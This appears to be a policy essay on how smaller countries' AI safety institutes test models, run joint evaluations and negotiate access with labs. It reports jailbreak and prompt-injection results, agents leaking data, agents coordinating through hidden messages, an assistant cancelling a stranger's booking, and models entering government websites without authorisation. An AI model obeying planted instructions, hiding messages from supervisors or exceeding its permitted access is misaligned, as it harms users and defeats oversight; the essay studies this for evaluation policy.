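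One team in the programme is building CIPHER, a system that would help civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, with people involved in its decisions. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, is studying the dangers of companion chatbots and designing safeguards for vulnerable users. The Vector Institute in Toronto compared the accuracy and reliability of 11 leading AI models. Of the programme's projects, this is the closest to the evaluations that the British institute runs.

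Academics usually want to publish their work, and other academics can then challenge their methods. Grants to academics are therefore a fairly dependable, though slow, way to produce research that outsiders can check.

The July guidance is the Canadian institute's own most useful publication so far. ISED recommends that when a data set is too dangerous to release, evaluators should describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with invented examples. Someone also has to keep a large share of the test questions secret so that developers cannot train on them, and the Canadian institute suggests that impartial bodies such as the Network's members are well suited to this. The work could give a small agency a lasting job. A secret test set costs far less to keep than a cyber range, and the agency wouldn't need to match the British institute's staff. But developers would have to trust the agency,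 and it would have to run its tests without letting them collect the questions.

In July 2025 Canada also signed a C$1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute to fund alignment research through the British-led Alignment Project. The sum is 2% of the Canadian institute's five-year budget. Canada can rely on British specialists to choose proposals instead of building its own selection process, but it gives up some control. That seems a sensible trade for alignment, since a method for keeping AI systems under control would be as useful in Canada as in Britain. It would make less sense for research on Canadian courts or dialects.

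In September 2026 Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the country was investing C$150 million in Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build a safer AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). Bengio, who won the Turing Award, led the International AI Safety Report. The investment is three times the institute's budget for its first five years, and enough to fund 750 projects of the average size that CIFAR funded in 2025.

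The argument for betting on a different way of building AI is that testing can only find faults in systems that other people have designed. If the usual approach leads to models that deceive their users, evaluations will document the problem but not solve it, while a different design might. Leading scientists are also easier to attract to a well-funded project of their own than to a ministry. A middle power with no frontier lab may have more influence by supplying a better idea than by inspecting an American model that many others have already inspected.

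A safer system protects people only if they use it or if the frontier labs copy its design. Canada could pay for a scientific success and still be exposed to models built elsewhere. Funding one research programme is also riskier than spreading the money, although research that needs a lot of computing power may not be possible on grants of C$200,000. Either way, the government will need some expertise of its own. Bengio's team should not be the only people who judge whether its AI is safe, and the Canadian institute is an obvious candidate for a second opinion. It would then have the same problem Korea had with Kanana, because one government would be paying for both the system and the test.

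### Australia

The Australian institute's first publication, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), is a long report on what can go wrong when AI agents interact. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned it from the Gradient Institute and published it in August 2026. The report sorts multi-agent situations by how much common authority there is over the agents.

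An insurer that runs several agents to process claims can change or stop any of them. When companies send their agents into a shared marketplace, they can agree on rules, but each controls only its own agent, and their interests may conflict. The open internet may have no common authority. The paper argues that new kinds of failure appear at each stage, and that the remedies move further out of any single organisation's reach. For example, a marketplace can expel a dishonest agent, but an agent on the open internet may first need a reliable way to find out whose agent it is dealing with.

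In some of the stranger failures, agents might coordinate through messages hidden in innocent-looking text, or act so quickly and in such numbers that their supervisors can no longer intervene. For each risk, Reid and colleagues identify who could act, and where nobody could, they describe the gap. That should help the Australian institute, which has to work out which regulator could deal with a problem.

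The report synthesises existing research and draws on consultations with ten people about industry practice. No agents were built and no experiments were run for it. Readers can check the argument against the references, and the licence lets anyone reuse the material. The report doesn't show how often the failures happen. It presents a selection of risks, weighted by the current evidence, and makes no policy recommendations. It also leaves out simpler failures that involve a single agent. The Medicare breach was one of these, and the government did not yet know about it when the report came out.

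The report shows that the department can choose a good subject and a competent contractor. It could already do this before it had an institute. In July 2025 it published an earlier Gradient study, *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025), which identified six ways groups of agents in a single environment can fail. Neither publication shows whether the institute can test a frontier model.

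The only evidence that the institute has tested frontier models is Charlton's July speech. The minister said that the institute was already "testing the most powerful models on the planet" with technical partners, and had begun in its first month of operations, but he named no model, partner, method or result. The claim is plausible but establishes very little, because anyone can pay for access to a released model, install the free Inspect software and start asking questions within a day. A few pages on one of the tests, written to the Canadian standard, would be much stronger evidence. Charlton also said that the government was building a national testing capability and not a think tank, yet the institute's first publication, a month later, was the sort of work a think tank does.

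The other main Australian project, CSIRO's work on alignment, also has British partners. It explores how people can oversee and verify AI systems that do more than a person can check. If an agent writes a hundred thousand lines of code overnight, nobody will read them all, so the supervisor needs a way to choose which parts to inspect, or another AI system to help. Charlton expected results later in 2026. CSIRO does not appear to have announced any by early December.

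Liming Zhu, a research director at CSIRO, set out some of the thinking behind such work in *The decades‑old 'AI alignment problem' has finally become a reality* (2026). He gives the example of an Australian who asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant found that the booking software didn't enforce its own limits, and when its user wanted to move up a waiting list, it cancelled a stranger's reservation. Zhu argues that more rules won't be enough, because nobody can foresee every route an agent might find. He asks how much supervision should come from outside the model, and whether the maker or the organisation or country responsible should control it. These are good questions for a public research agency, but the essay doesn't report any results.

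### Japan and Singapore

Like Australia and Canada, Japan has published more about methods than about named models. AISI Japan's progress report, *AISIの活動状況（2025年度）*, lists guides to safety evaluation and to red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The institute revised the red-teaming guide after trying it on a prototype AI system. It also released an open-source testing tool and data set. Companies can use the tool on their own products, and critics can check it for mistakes.

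Singapore's institute has written advice on testing complete AI systems, such as a bank's customer-service assistant with its databases and filters, rather than the model alone. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the advice covers how to build a realistic test environment and how to measure both what a system achieved and how it got there. Most organisations in middle powers will buy or adapt AI systems and never train a frontier model, so this work may be more useful to them than another ranking.

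Methods are also safer to publish than test results. No company objects to a guide, but an agency that reports a poor result for a named product can lose the company's cooperation. Publishing those results is the hardest part of the job, and an agency that publishes only guides has avoided it.

### What local tests add

Australia has already shown that a country can advise its organisations using another country's test results. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and Australian organisations needed to know how much its hacking skills threatened them. On 30 April the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) published advice that relied heavily on the British institute's test. According to ASD (2026), the model was the first to chain single tasks into a complete intrusion without human help, though it was not dramatically better than its predecessors at the tasks themselves.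 ASD also noted the test's limits, including the lack of active defenders. The model often got stuck in more complex networks, particularly at the boundary between office computers and industrial equipment.

This was sensible. Australian companies use much the same software as British ones, and ASD's main advice was to install updates promptly, expose fewer systems to the internet and prepare for a breach. Repeating the test in Australia would hardly have changed that advice. Australia also could not have done so in three weeks from scratch, because a cyber range can take five months to build.

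Borrowing findings still had two weaknesses. First, a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed the British institute's industrial range, which overturned the reassuring finding about industrial equipment. An agency that borrows a finding therefore has to keep checking for later results that overturn it. Second, the British institute could not tell ASD whether a particular Australian water company or hospital was better or worse protected than the simulated network. Only someone with access to Australian systems could find that out, as KISA did for one company in Korea.

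The table sorts the published work by whether anyone else was likely to have done it. The answers are judgements, and the third column refers to what is public.

| Work | Would anyone else have done it? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Korean evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5 | Probably no foreign agency; a private Korean tester could have | Partly, if the institute releases some questions and marking rules |
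| Korean tests of 42 models | Others probably tested many of the foreign models; fewer tested the Korean ones | No, apart from Kanana; the list has no data |
| KISA's simulated attack on a Korean company | Only someone with the company's consent | No, and secrecy is reasonable until the company repairs the flaws |
| Canadian grants on fake evidence in court and on dialects | Not with Canada's courts and speakers in mind | Yes, if the researchers publish |
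| Gradient Institute's framework for AI agents | Yes, a similar group abroad could have | Yes, by following its reasoning and references |
| Australian tests of frontier models | Probably, since other institutes test the same models | No; the government has named no model or result |

The agencies' work that nobody else would have done mostly concerns particular languages, national institutions or domestic companies. The clearest example is the joint testing by several institutes of whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Canada contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

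Private testers may take over some of the domestic work. For *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다*, Jeong Hyeon-jeong (2026) visited both the Korean institute and Selectstar, a Korean company that designs tests and mock attacks for other businesses' AI services. Such a firm can give a paying customer a detailed private report. The public agency's advantage is that it can publish a result the customer dislikes, but it loses that advantage whenever it lets the customer refuse publication.

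A small agency should not spend money repeating another agency's test if the repeat only adds runs. Suppose Britain runs a test ten times and gets two successes, and Australia repeats it with the same result. The combined success rate is still 20%, and the 95% confidence interval narrows from 6–51% to 8–42%. Ten more runs in London would have narrowed it just as much and cost only the computing.

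The better reason for a second team to repeat a test is that more runs of the first version can't reveal a mistake in its set-up. Suppose that one evaluation in ten has a fault that hides a dangerous ability, such as a broken tool or a badly written prompt. A second team that builds its own version will also make such a mistake one time in ten. If the two teams' mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the ability only one time in a hundred. A team that borrows the first team's range, software and settings will inherit many of the same faults, so its agreement is much weaker evidence. Even the best-equipped testers make mistakes, as the Zero Energy error showed, though that error could exaggerate a model's ability rather than hide it.

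A full rebuild would defeat the purpose of saving money, but a small agency can get part of the benefit cheaply by keeping the borrowed tasks, writing its own prompts, choosing its own tools for the model, and having its staff read the logs before they see the original team's conclusions. This would help show whether the first result depended on the original team's choices.

Repeating published tests also trains an institute's staff. An institute whose engineers have never reproduced a known result will have trouble persuading anyone to believe a surprising result. If the Australian institute first repeated a published British test and got a very different answer, it would learn something about its own methods at little risk. A minister would then have more reason to trust it with a question no other country had studied.

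Most of the benefit of these tests is lost if the agency keeps the results to itself. The Korean institute's 42 evaluations could have given other countries many second opinions, including on American models that their citizens were using. Other institutes may have received some of the results privately, but the public did not benefit from them. Releasing the old scores now would be less useful because newer versions have replaced many of the models, but it would still let outsiders see how well the institute's methods had worked.

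## Joint testing and agreements among the institutes

Governments use the word "cooperation" for several things. One institute can share its methods with another by giving it test tasks, software or advice on grading. Several institutes can run or grade the same test and compare the results. One institute can also accept another's result without testing the model, much as one country recognises another's driving licences.

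Borrowing methods, testing jointly and recognizing another institute's results save very different amounts of work. A small agency that borrows methods doesn't have to invent its own, but it still has to run the test. A joint test can take more staff time than testing alone, because the partners first have to agree on definitions. Recognition would save the most work, since an institute of 40 people could skip a test, but it also requires the most trust. Australia came close to recognition when it based its advice about Claude Mythos Preview on a British test, though it did so by choice and from published findings.

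### What the Network's members have promised

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the statement called for "complementarity and interoperability" between institutes but defined no specific goals. It said cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and developing evaluations together, wording that committed governments to none of these activities. Germany and Italy signed the statement but were not among the Network's first members, while Kenya was a first member but had not signed.

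The Network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia joined a year before it announced an institute, so membership doesn't prove capacity. At the launch, the members issued a mission statement that prioritized research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all stages of development. These priorities don't require members to run tests, share costs or disclose findings.

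Canada hosted the Network's third meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, where members decided on priorities and governance, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Canada and Australia also lead the Network's research on the risks of synthetic content, and their research agenda came out that month. Writing an agenda was a sensible choice for two small institutes because it takes knowledge of the field but no expensive equipment. The agenda only helps if somebody then pays for the research, as Canada has done with its project on fake evidence in the courts.

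In December 2025, the members met in San Diego and dropped the name International Network of AI Safety Institutes. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that the mandate changed too. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became the Network's coordinator. A government can support better measurement without agreeing that AI models are dangerous, so the new name probably made it easier to keep all ten members. It also narrowed their shared aims. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology described the focus as helping partners develop rigorous and practical ways of testing advanced AI, which amounts to sharing methods.

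The Network has since done roughly that. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out what the members agreed on and what they had yet to settle. The guidance for outside testers followed in July. According to the UK AI Security Institute, it covers how to choose benchmarks, keep evaluations comparable, bring out a model's full ability and keep useful logs. The guidance is voluntary, but it will make it easier for institutes that follow it to compare their results.

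### The second exercise: ten languages

The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. The UK AI Security Institute describes their aim as refining best practices for testing. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a small trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The later two were much larger.

| Exercise | Models | Test | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
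| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Trial of general abilities | American, British and Singaporean institutes |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia also ran one language each |
| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
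| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks, ten attempts at each | Britain, the EU and Australia |

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led with Japan. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from public sets into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Singapore put the prompts to the two models and had a third model judge the answers. Native speakers at the institutes then graded the answers too, and their grades took precedence. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

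On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The results label the models only A and B, so readers know which two models took part but not which did worse. Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, though all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. But on privacy, the English answers were worse than those in several other languages.

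Jailbreaking was a serious weakness that the averages obscure. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of these attacks. In Japan's own run, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

The Korean institute found 127 cases in which an attack on the models worked in only one of the two languages, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If language made no difference, chance would produce a split this lopsided less than once in a million exercises, assuming the cases are independent. That assumption is not quite true, since some attacks resemble one another. Korean users of these models had weaker protection than English speakers, and Korean graders were needed to establish this.

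### What Canada's languages added

The Canadian institute contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu. Cantonese is among the ten languages Canadians speak most at home, but neither model listed it as supported. One model answered entirely in English for half of the Cantonese prompts and in Mandarin for 42%. The answers were reasonably safe, and the Canadian team found no significant difference between Cantonese and English in the rate of unacceptable answers. But a Cantonese speaker who reads little English or Mandarin would have had trouble using them.

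The team compared 496 pairs of English and Farsi answers. In 21 pairs, only the English answer was acceptable. Most of these Farsi answers gave broadly safe advice but included an unsafe detail. For example, when a user asked for secret information from a defence ministry, the models refused in both languages, but in Farsi one went on to recommend sharing such information through messaging apps such as Telegram. The judging model passed all of these answers.

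Some answers were harmless only because the model could barely use the language. Vij and colleagues give the example of a question in Telugu about whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's father. The model produced several lines of nonsense and then switched to English to discuss the actress Reese Witherspoon. Testers cannot tell from such an answer whether the model's safeguards would hold if its Telugu were better.

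Canada's most useful contribution may have been its objection to a prompt that tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer would have been lawful there. This is a problem for recognizing other institutes' results, because Canada could accept Singapore's record of what the model answered but could not automatically accept the verdict that the answer was wrong.

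### How much depended on the grader

Human and machine graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%.

In the Japanese results for one set of 400 prompts, human graders found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the judging model caught 41 of them. For the second model, it caught 11 out of 30. It never marked an answer as unacceptable when the humans had accepted it. The Japanese team therefore thought it promising as a screening tool, but that seems too favourable because it missed about half of the unacceptable answers. An agency that relied on it alone would have reported that about 90% of the first model's answers were acceptable, when the human figure was 80%.

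The judge usually erred because an answer opened with a warning before giving harmful help. Sometimes the mistake was more basic. The French institute reports a test in which the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. The model answered that it couldn't reveal the password but could remind the user that the password was not "Delta012". The judge counted the password as protected even though the answer contained it.

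Human graders were not fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The French and English graders disagreed about two very similar answers on disabling copyright protection, because only the French grader thought the details were specific enough to act on. Grading therefore has to be part of any shared test. If ten institutes use the same prompts but judge the answers by different standards, results may differ between countries only because the graders do.

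### The third exercise: agents

The third exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on its two parts. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each agent received a task and a set of simulated tools, such as one for sending email. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. In some, the user was merely careless, for example asking the agent to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

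Across the nine languages, one agent passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%. An agent could fail by behaving dangerously, but also by refusing an innocent request or being unable to work the tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed in execution. The French institute concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret, so it would be a poor basis for deciding whether to use an agent in a hospital.

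The Canadian team's work on Farsi shows how such a number can mislead. In the fraud tasks, both agents did considerably worse in Farsi than in English. But in the tasks on sensitive information, the weaker agent's pass rate was eight percentage points higher in Farsi. The team read the records and concluded that this agent was worse at carrying out the hidden instructions in Farsi, not more careful. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A foreign institute with only the score could have concluded that the weaker agent was more careful in Farsi.

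The samples were also small. The stronger agent passed 57.1% of the 156 tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If we treat these as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the true difference could be large or zero. Both languages used the same tasks, so comparing each task with its translation would give a more precise estimate.

Other members altered the test to see what would change. Korea ran one model at 11 settings of temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, and repeated each five times. The setting made no significant difference to safety. Korea also compared models of different sizes and found that larger ones generally passed more often, with one exception that it could not fully explain. France tried a different instruction for the judging model. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. When Singapore adapted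 these for Hindi, it replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with an Indian one to make the test more realistic.

The judging models did even worse at grading agents than at grading chat. One disagreed with human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%.

Britain led the second part, on cybersecurity. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and Canada, Kenya and Korea helped to analyse them. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any setting, so a success rate is hardly informative unless the benchmark is described too. The two models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on an easier set of 79 tasks, but in only 10.5% and 8.2% on a professional-level set of 40.

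Raising the temperature from the lowest to the highest setting cut one model's average score on the easier set by about 39% but hardly changed the other's. (The list of key findings at the end of the publication swaps the two models.) Doubling the token limit brought almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts per task to ten hardly reduced the uncertainty. Findings like these can save a small agency money, although stronger models may make better use of a larger budget.

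Several failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and the mistake caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Searches of the records found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. All three institutes that ran the test used the same tasks, so repeating it at another institute could not have exposed the wrong file name, which was found by reading the records.

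### Whether pooling makes up for small size

Pooling lets ten institutes share the work and avoid duplicating research, which CSIS calls an economy of scale. In the second exercise, however, the gain came mostly from combining the institutes' knowledge of their languages and of how speakers use AI. No institute is likely to have a person with this knowledge for all ten languages, and small countries have as much of it as large ones. Even a small institute could spare the time for the grading. A full set of 699 prompts put to two models produced about 1,400 answers in each language. If a grader needs two minutes per answer, that is about 47 hours of work per language, or 470 hours for ten, which one person could do in about three months.

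Taking part also improved the institutes' methods. In the second exercise, graders could see which model had written an answer and the judging model's verdict on it, which may have swayed them. The Japanese team suggested hiding this information. In the third exercise, the organisers left the verdicts off the graders' main worksheet and used two judging models instead of one. Australia gained practice before it had an institute. Its contributors came from CSIRO's data science arm, the Gradient Institute, a university and two private firms, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

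But the ten samples were small, and combining them doesn't make the result for any one language more certain. Grading another thousand answers in Cantonese, for example, would not reduce the uncertainty about Korean. Most results came from a single run in each language, and one person did all the grading in Farsi. An institute with more money would have done better here, because it could have hired a second Farsi speaker and run the test again.

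Pooling also made the smaller members dependent on the larger ones. Singapore ran the second exercise in all ten languages, wrote the guide for graders and led the analysis. It did much the same for the first part of the third exercise. The Network has no secretariat that could take over if Singapore lost interest or Britain no longer wanted to coordinate. Singapore's testing software is free to download, but somebody would still have to organise nine governments.

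The published exercises left out the risks that worry governments most. None tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or would deceive its overseers. None covered a model before its release. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) says that the third exercise was meant to improve testing methods, not to rank models. That is a fair aim, but it limits how far the exercises can support the claim that small institutes together equal a large one. The exercises also used public benchmarks, so the members never had to trust one another with confidential material.

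The joint tests were also slow. The institutes finished the language tests by February 2025, but the full evaluation report didn't come out until the middle of that year. The Australian Signals Directorate could not have waited that long before advising on Mythos Preview, so a result from London was more useful to it than a joint exercise would have been.

An arrangement between joint testing and recognition might be faster. One institute would run the test and send the records to its partners, and each partner would grade a sample of them according to its own law and language. Canada, for example, would avoid the expense of rerunning the test without having to accept a foreign view of copyright. Any fault in the test's set-up would still affect every partner's results, but the partners would be more likely to notice it.

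### What agreements between two institutes oblige them to do

In principle, two institutes can agree on more than ten can. In May 2026, Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes. Charlton said that these gave the Australian institute access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced AI. He did not say how much the partners would share, how soon, or whether they could refuse. The most concrete joint work he described was CSIRO's alignment project, which has British partners.

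Canada and Britain have the longest record. They announced a partnership on the science of AI safety in May 2024 and renewed it on 13 October 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) gives the terms in unusual detail. The two governments "will" improve how they share information and establish regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also work on standards to help each country recognise appropriate security practices, though this does not extend to recognising test results. They will only be "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

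The statement's firmest promise is to talk regularly. Staff exchanges and shared tests would help a small institute more, but after more than two years of partnership they are still only possibilities, with no money or deadline attached. Canada did put money into the Alignment Project, so the partnership has had some substance, and that commitment is easy to check because it specified a sum.

Japan and Korea have promised even less. Their institutes held a first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants. Akinai Kanehiro (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*, reports that the Japanese side presented its project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japan, and the Korean side presented its work on attacking models that handle images and sound as well as text. The two sides also discussed evaluation across languages and cultures. The Japanese announcement mentioned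 no signed document or plan for joint work.

| Partners | Date | Firmest undertaking | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that signed the Seoul statement | May 2024 | None; cooperation "may include" several activities | Goals and ways of working |
| Australia with Britain, and Australia with Canada | May 2026 | Access to shared methods, expertise and intelligence, in the minister's description | How much, how soon and on what conditions |
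| Canada with Britain | Renewed October 2026 | Regular exchanges on capabilities, risks and methods | Staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |
| Japan with Korea | October 2026 | None; a two-day workshop | Any joint project |

The workshop could still be one of the more useful items in the table. In the second exercise, Japanese and Korean were both among the languages in which models resisted jailbreaks least well, so the two countries' institutes share a problem that is less pressing for London and Washington. They could write a shared set of attacks in both languages without a treaty. Korea and Singapore's joint test of whether agents leak data has already shown that two institutes can produce detailed results together.

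Covering the whole Network with agreements of this kind would be tedious. Its ten members would need 45 agreements, one for each pair, and each institute would have to negotiate and maintain nine of them. This is one reason to keep a larger forum even if the most serious exchanges happen elsewhere.

### Secrets and the United States

Canada and Britain intend to send sensitive reports through "appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partners Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have handled one another's secrets for decades, so their channels make sense for reporting, say, a working method of breaking into a power company. Four of the five belong to the Network, but its other members (Korea, Japan, Singapore, France, Kenya and the EU) are outside the arrangement.

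Only some middle powers can receive such a report. The Australian government can, although its institute is new and has published no test of a frontier model. The Korean institute has evaluated 42 models but would have to get the same warning some other way. Britain could write a second version without the dangerous details, much as the Canadian institute's guidance recommends for different readers. Korea would then know what to test for, although it would have to repeat some of the work.

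The Network also has no power over companies. If a frontier lab lets the British institute examine a model on condition that it not share the details, the other members cannot change that condition. Membership may help an institute earn a company's trust in the long run. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) reports that some labs had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work. Canada doesn't gain that reputation by being a member of the same network.

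American priorities have shifted since the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the Network. After the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hosted the San Diego meeting, its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. NIST (2026) added that the members' early consensus reflected many of the center's own efforts. The emphasis on national interest is not entirely new. In 2024, CSIS was already recommending that Washington use the Network to advance American interests, since the resulting rules would mostly affect American companies.

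American involvement helps the middle powers because US companies are more likely to take a testing method seriously if their own government helped to write it. The danger is that the Network will neglect whatever the US government doesn't care to measure. So far the other members have been able to work around this. They didn't need American permission to find, for example, that the models they tested were easier to trick in Korean. The lists of participants in the second and third exercises include every member except the United States, although the British-led cybersecurity tests used software that the American center had written.

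## What companies let the agencies see

None of the Network's joint exercises covered a model before its release. A government that wants to examine an unreleased model has to ask the company that built it, and companies have given some governments far more access than they have given others. The British institute tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The Korean institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, but the science ministry told Money Today that the institute had never tested one before release.

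### Five kinds of access

Access to a model is a matter of degree, and a ladder with five rungs gives a fair picture of it.

The lowest level of access is public use, in which anyone with an account can question the model and record the answers. Testers can learn how the product responds to ordinary users, whether its safeguards work in Korean, and how often it refuses harmless requests. They learn much less about how much it could help a skilled attacker who got past its refusals.

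In the next form of access, the company removes safeguards by switching off the filters that block dangerous requests or by supplying a version of the model that refuses less. Testers can then measure what the model can do, as the British institute did with GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. They also need the ordinary version to find out how much protection the safeguards add.

An agency with pre-release access may run the same tests as it would after launch, but it runs them while the company can still fix a fault or postpone the launch. If the agency starts on launch day, people who want to misuse the model already have access to it.

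Internal documents and incident records cover things that nobody can discover by using a product, such as what went wrong in training or when the company's staff would call the police. The Medicare breach is an example. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) admitted that the company's models had entered Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". An Australian agency could have tested ChatGPT for months without seeing any sign of this, so the country depended on OpenAI to report it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found both the timing and the method of the first disclosure inadequate.

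The highest level of access is to the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. An agency that holds them can run the model on its own computers, retrain it to see how easily its safeguards can be removed, and study its internal workings for signs of deception. It can also repeat a test years after the company has withdrawn the product, and it can keep its questions secret, whereas a tester who uses a company's service sends every question to the company's computers.

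The order of the rungs is approximate. Anyone can download an open-weight model without seeing the developer's internal documents about it, and a company may report an incident to a government that it would not trust with an unreleased model.

| Access | A question it can answer | Who has had it |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | Do the safeguards work for Korean speakers? | Any agency |
| Safeguards removed | Could the model break into a company's network? | The British institute; in Korea, the internet security agency KISA, with a model that has looser safeguards |
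| Pre-release access | Should the company fix something before launch? | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British institute; Japan's institute, by Anthropic's account |
| Internal documents and incident records | Why did staff not report a dangerous user? | The Canadian institute was negotiating for some in April 2026; Australia learned of the Medicare breach after three months |
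| Weights | Can someone retrain the model to remove its safeguards? | Any agency, for open-weight models |

### What the memorandums contain

The Australian institute lists memorandums of understanding with frontier labs among the ways it works on AI safety. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), signed on 1 April 2026, is "not intended to have legal effect". Most of it concerns other matters, including energy supply, data centres, start-ups and worker training, and only two of its nine specific undertakings deal with safety. The main safety undertaking is for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as the Australian institute, to promote a shared understanding of AI's capabilities and risks. The memorandum contains nothing about access to models, testing before release or evaluations.

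Anthropic (2026) described the same agreement more generously in its announcement, promising to share its findings on new capabilities and risks with the Australian institute and to "participate in joint safety and security evaluations". It said this mirrored its arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes, where governments had received early access. An Australian official could fairly quote the announcement if Anthropic went back on it, which would embarrass the company, but couldn't point to a clause that Anthropic had signed. The memorandum allows for separate arrangements, so the two sides may have agreed on something more detailed in private.

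Microsoft's memorandum, signed three weeks later, is more specific about safety. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026), the company will discuss "methods for evaluating high-risk capabilities" with the institute. That could help a new team avoid some mistakes, although a company can explain how it tests a model without letting anyone else test it. Microsoft also intends to work with the institute on people who become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots. To study this well, researchers would want records of how long people use these chatbots and what happens to the heaviest users. The memorandum doesn't offer such records, and it too has no legal effect.

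Korea signed two memorandums in one week. In one, signed on 16 June 2026, its institute and OpenAI agreed to share knowledge about testing methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and to exchange technical information for an evaluation system suited to Korean language and society. Digital Today reports that they left the specific tasks and schedule for later talks. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) notes that only the American, British and Japanese institutes had previously signed with the company. About seven weeks later, Money Today reported that Korea still had no legal or institutional channel for receiving a model in advance. The science ministry did not answer when asked whether it would introduce one.

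The ministry's agreement with Anthropic followed on 18 June. Kim Mi-jeong of ZDNet Korea reports that it provides for evaluating safety and misuse risks in Korean, attacking autonomous agents to find their weaknesses, and quickly sharing information on cyber threats. An agency could do most of this work with a released model. Kim also mentions an earlier partnership with Google DeepMind but gives no terms for testing its models.

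Canada's memorandum with Cohere helps less here, whatever its terms, because Cohere trains no frontier models. The Canadian institute could examine everything the company has and still know nothing about OpenAI's next model, though the work might be good practice.

### What American testers get

Five companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) take part in pre-release testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Money Today. At the end of June, Anthropic undertook in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give government partners early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its technical staff would work beside the government's testers, and it would supply "a significant compute allocation" for their research. It would also tell officials quickly about serious ways of bypassing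 its safeguards.

Anthropic's memorandum with Australia, which its chief executive had signed three months earlier, contains none of this. The comparison is a little unfair, because the company had worked with the Americans on pre-release testing for nearly two years, while the Australian institute had only just opened. Anthropic also wrote its list at the end of a dispute in which the US government had shut down its newest products, so it had strong reasons to be accommodating.

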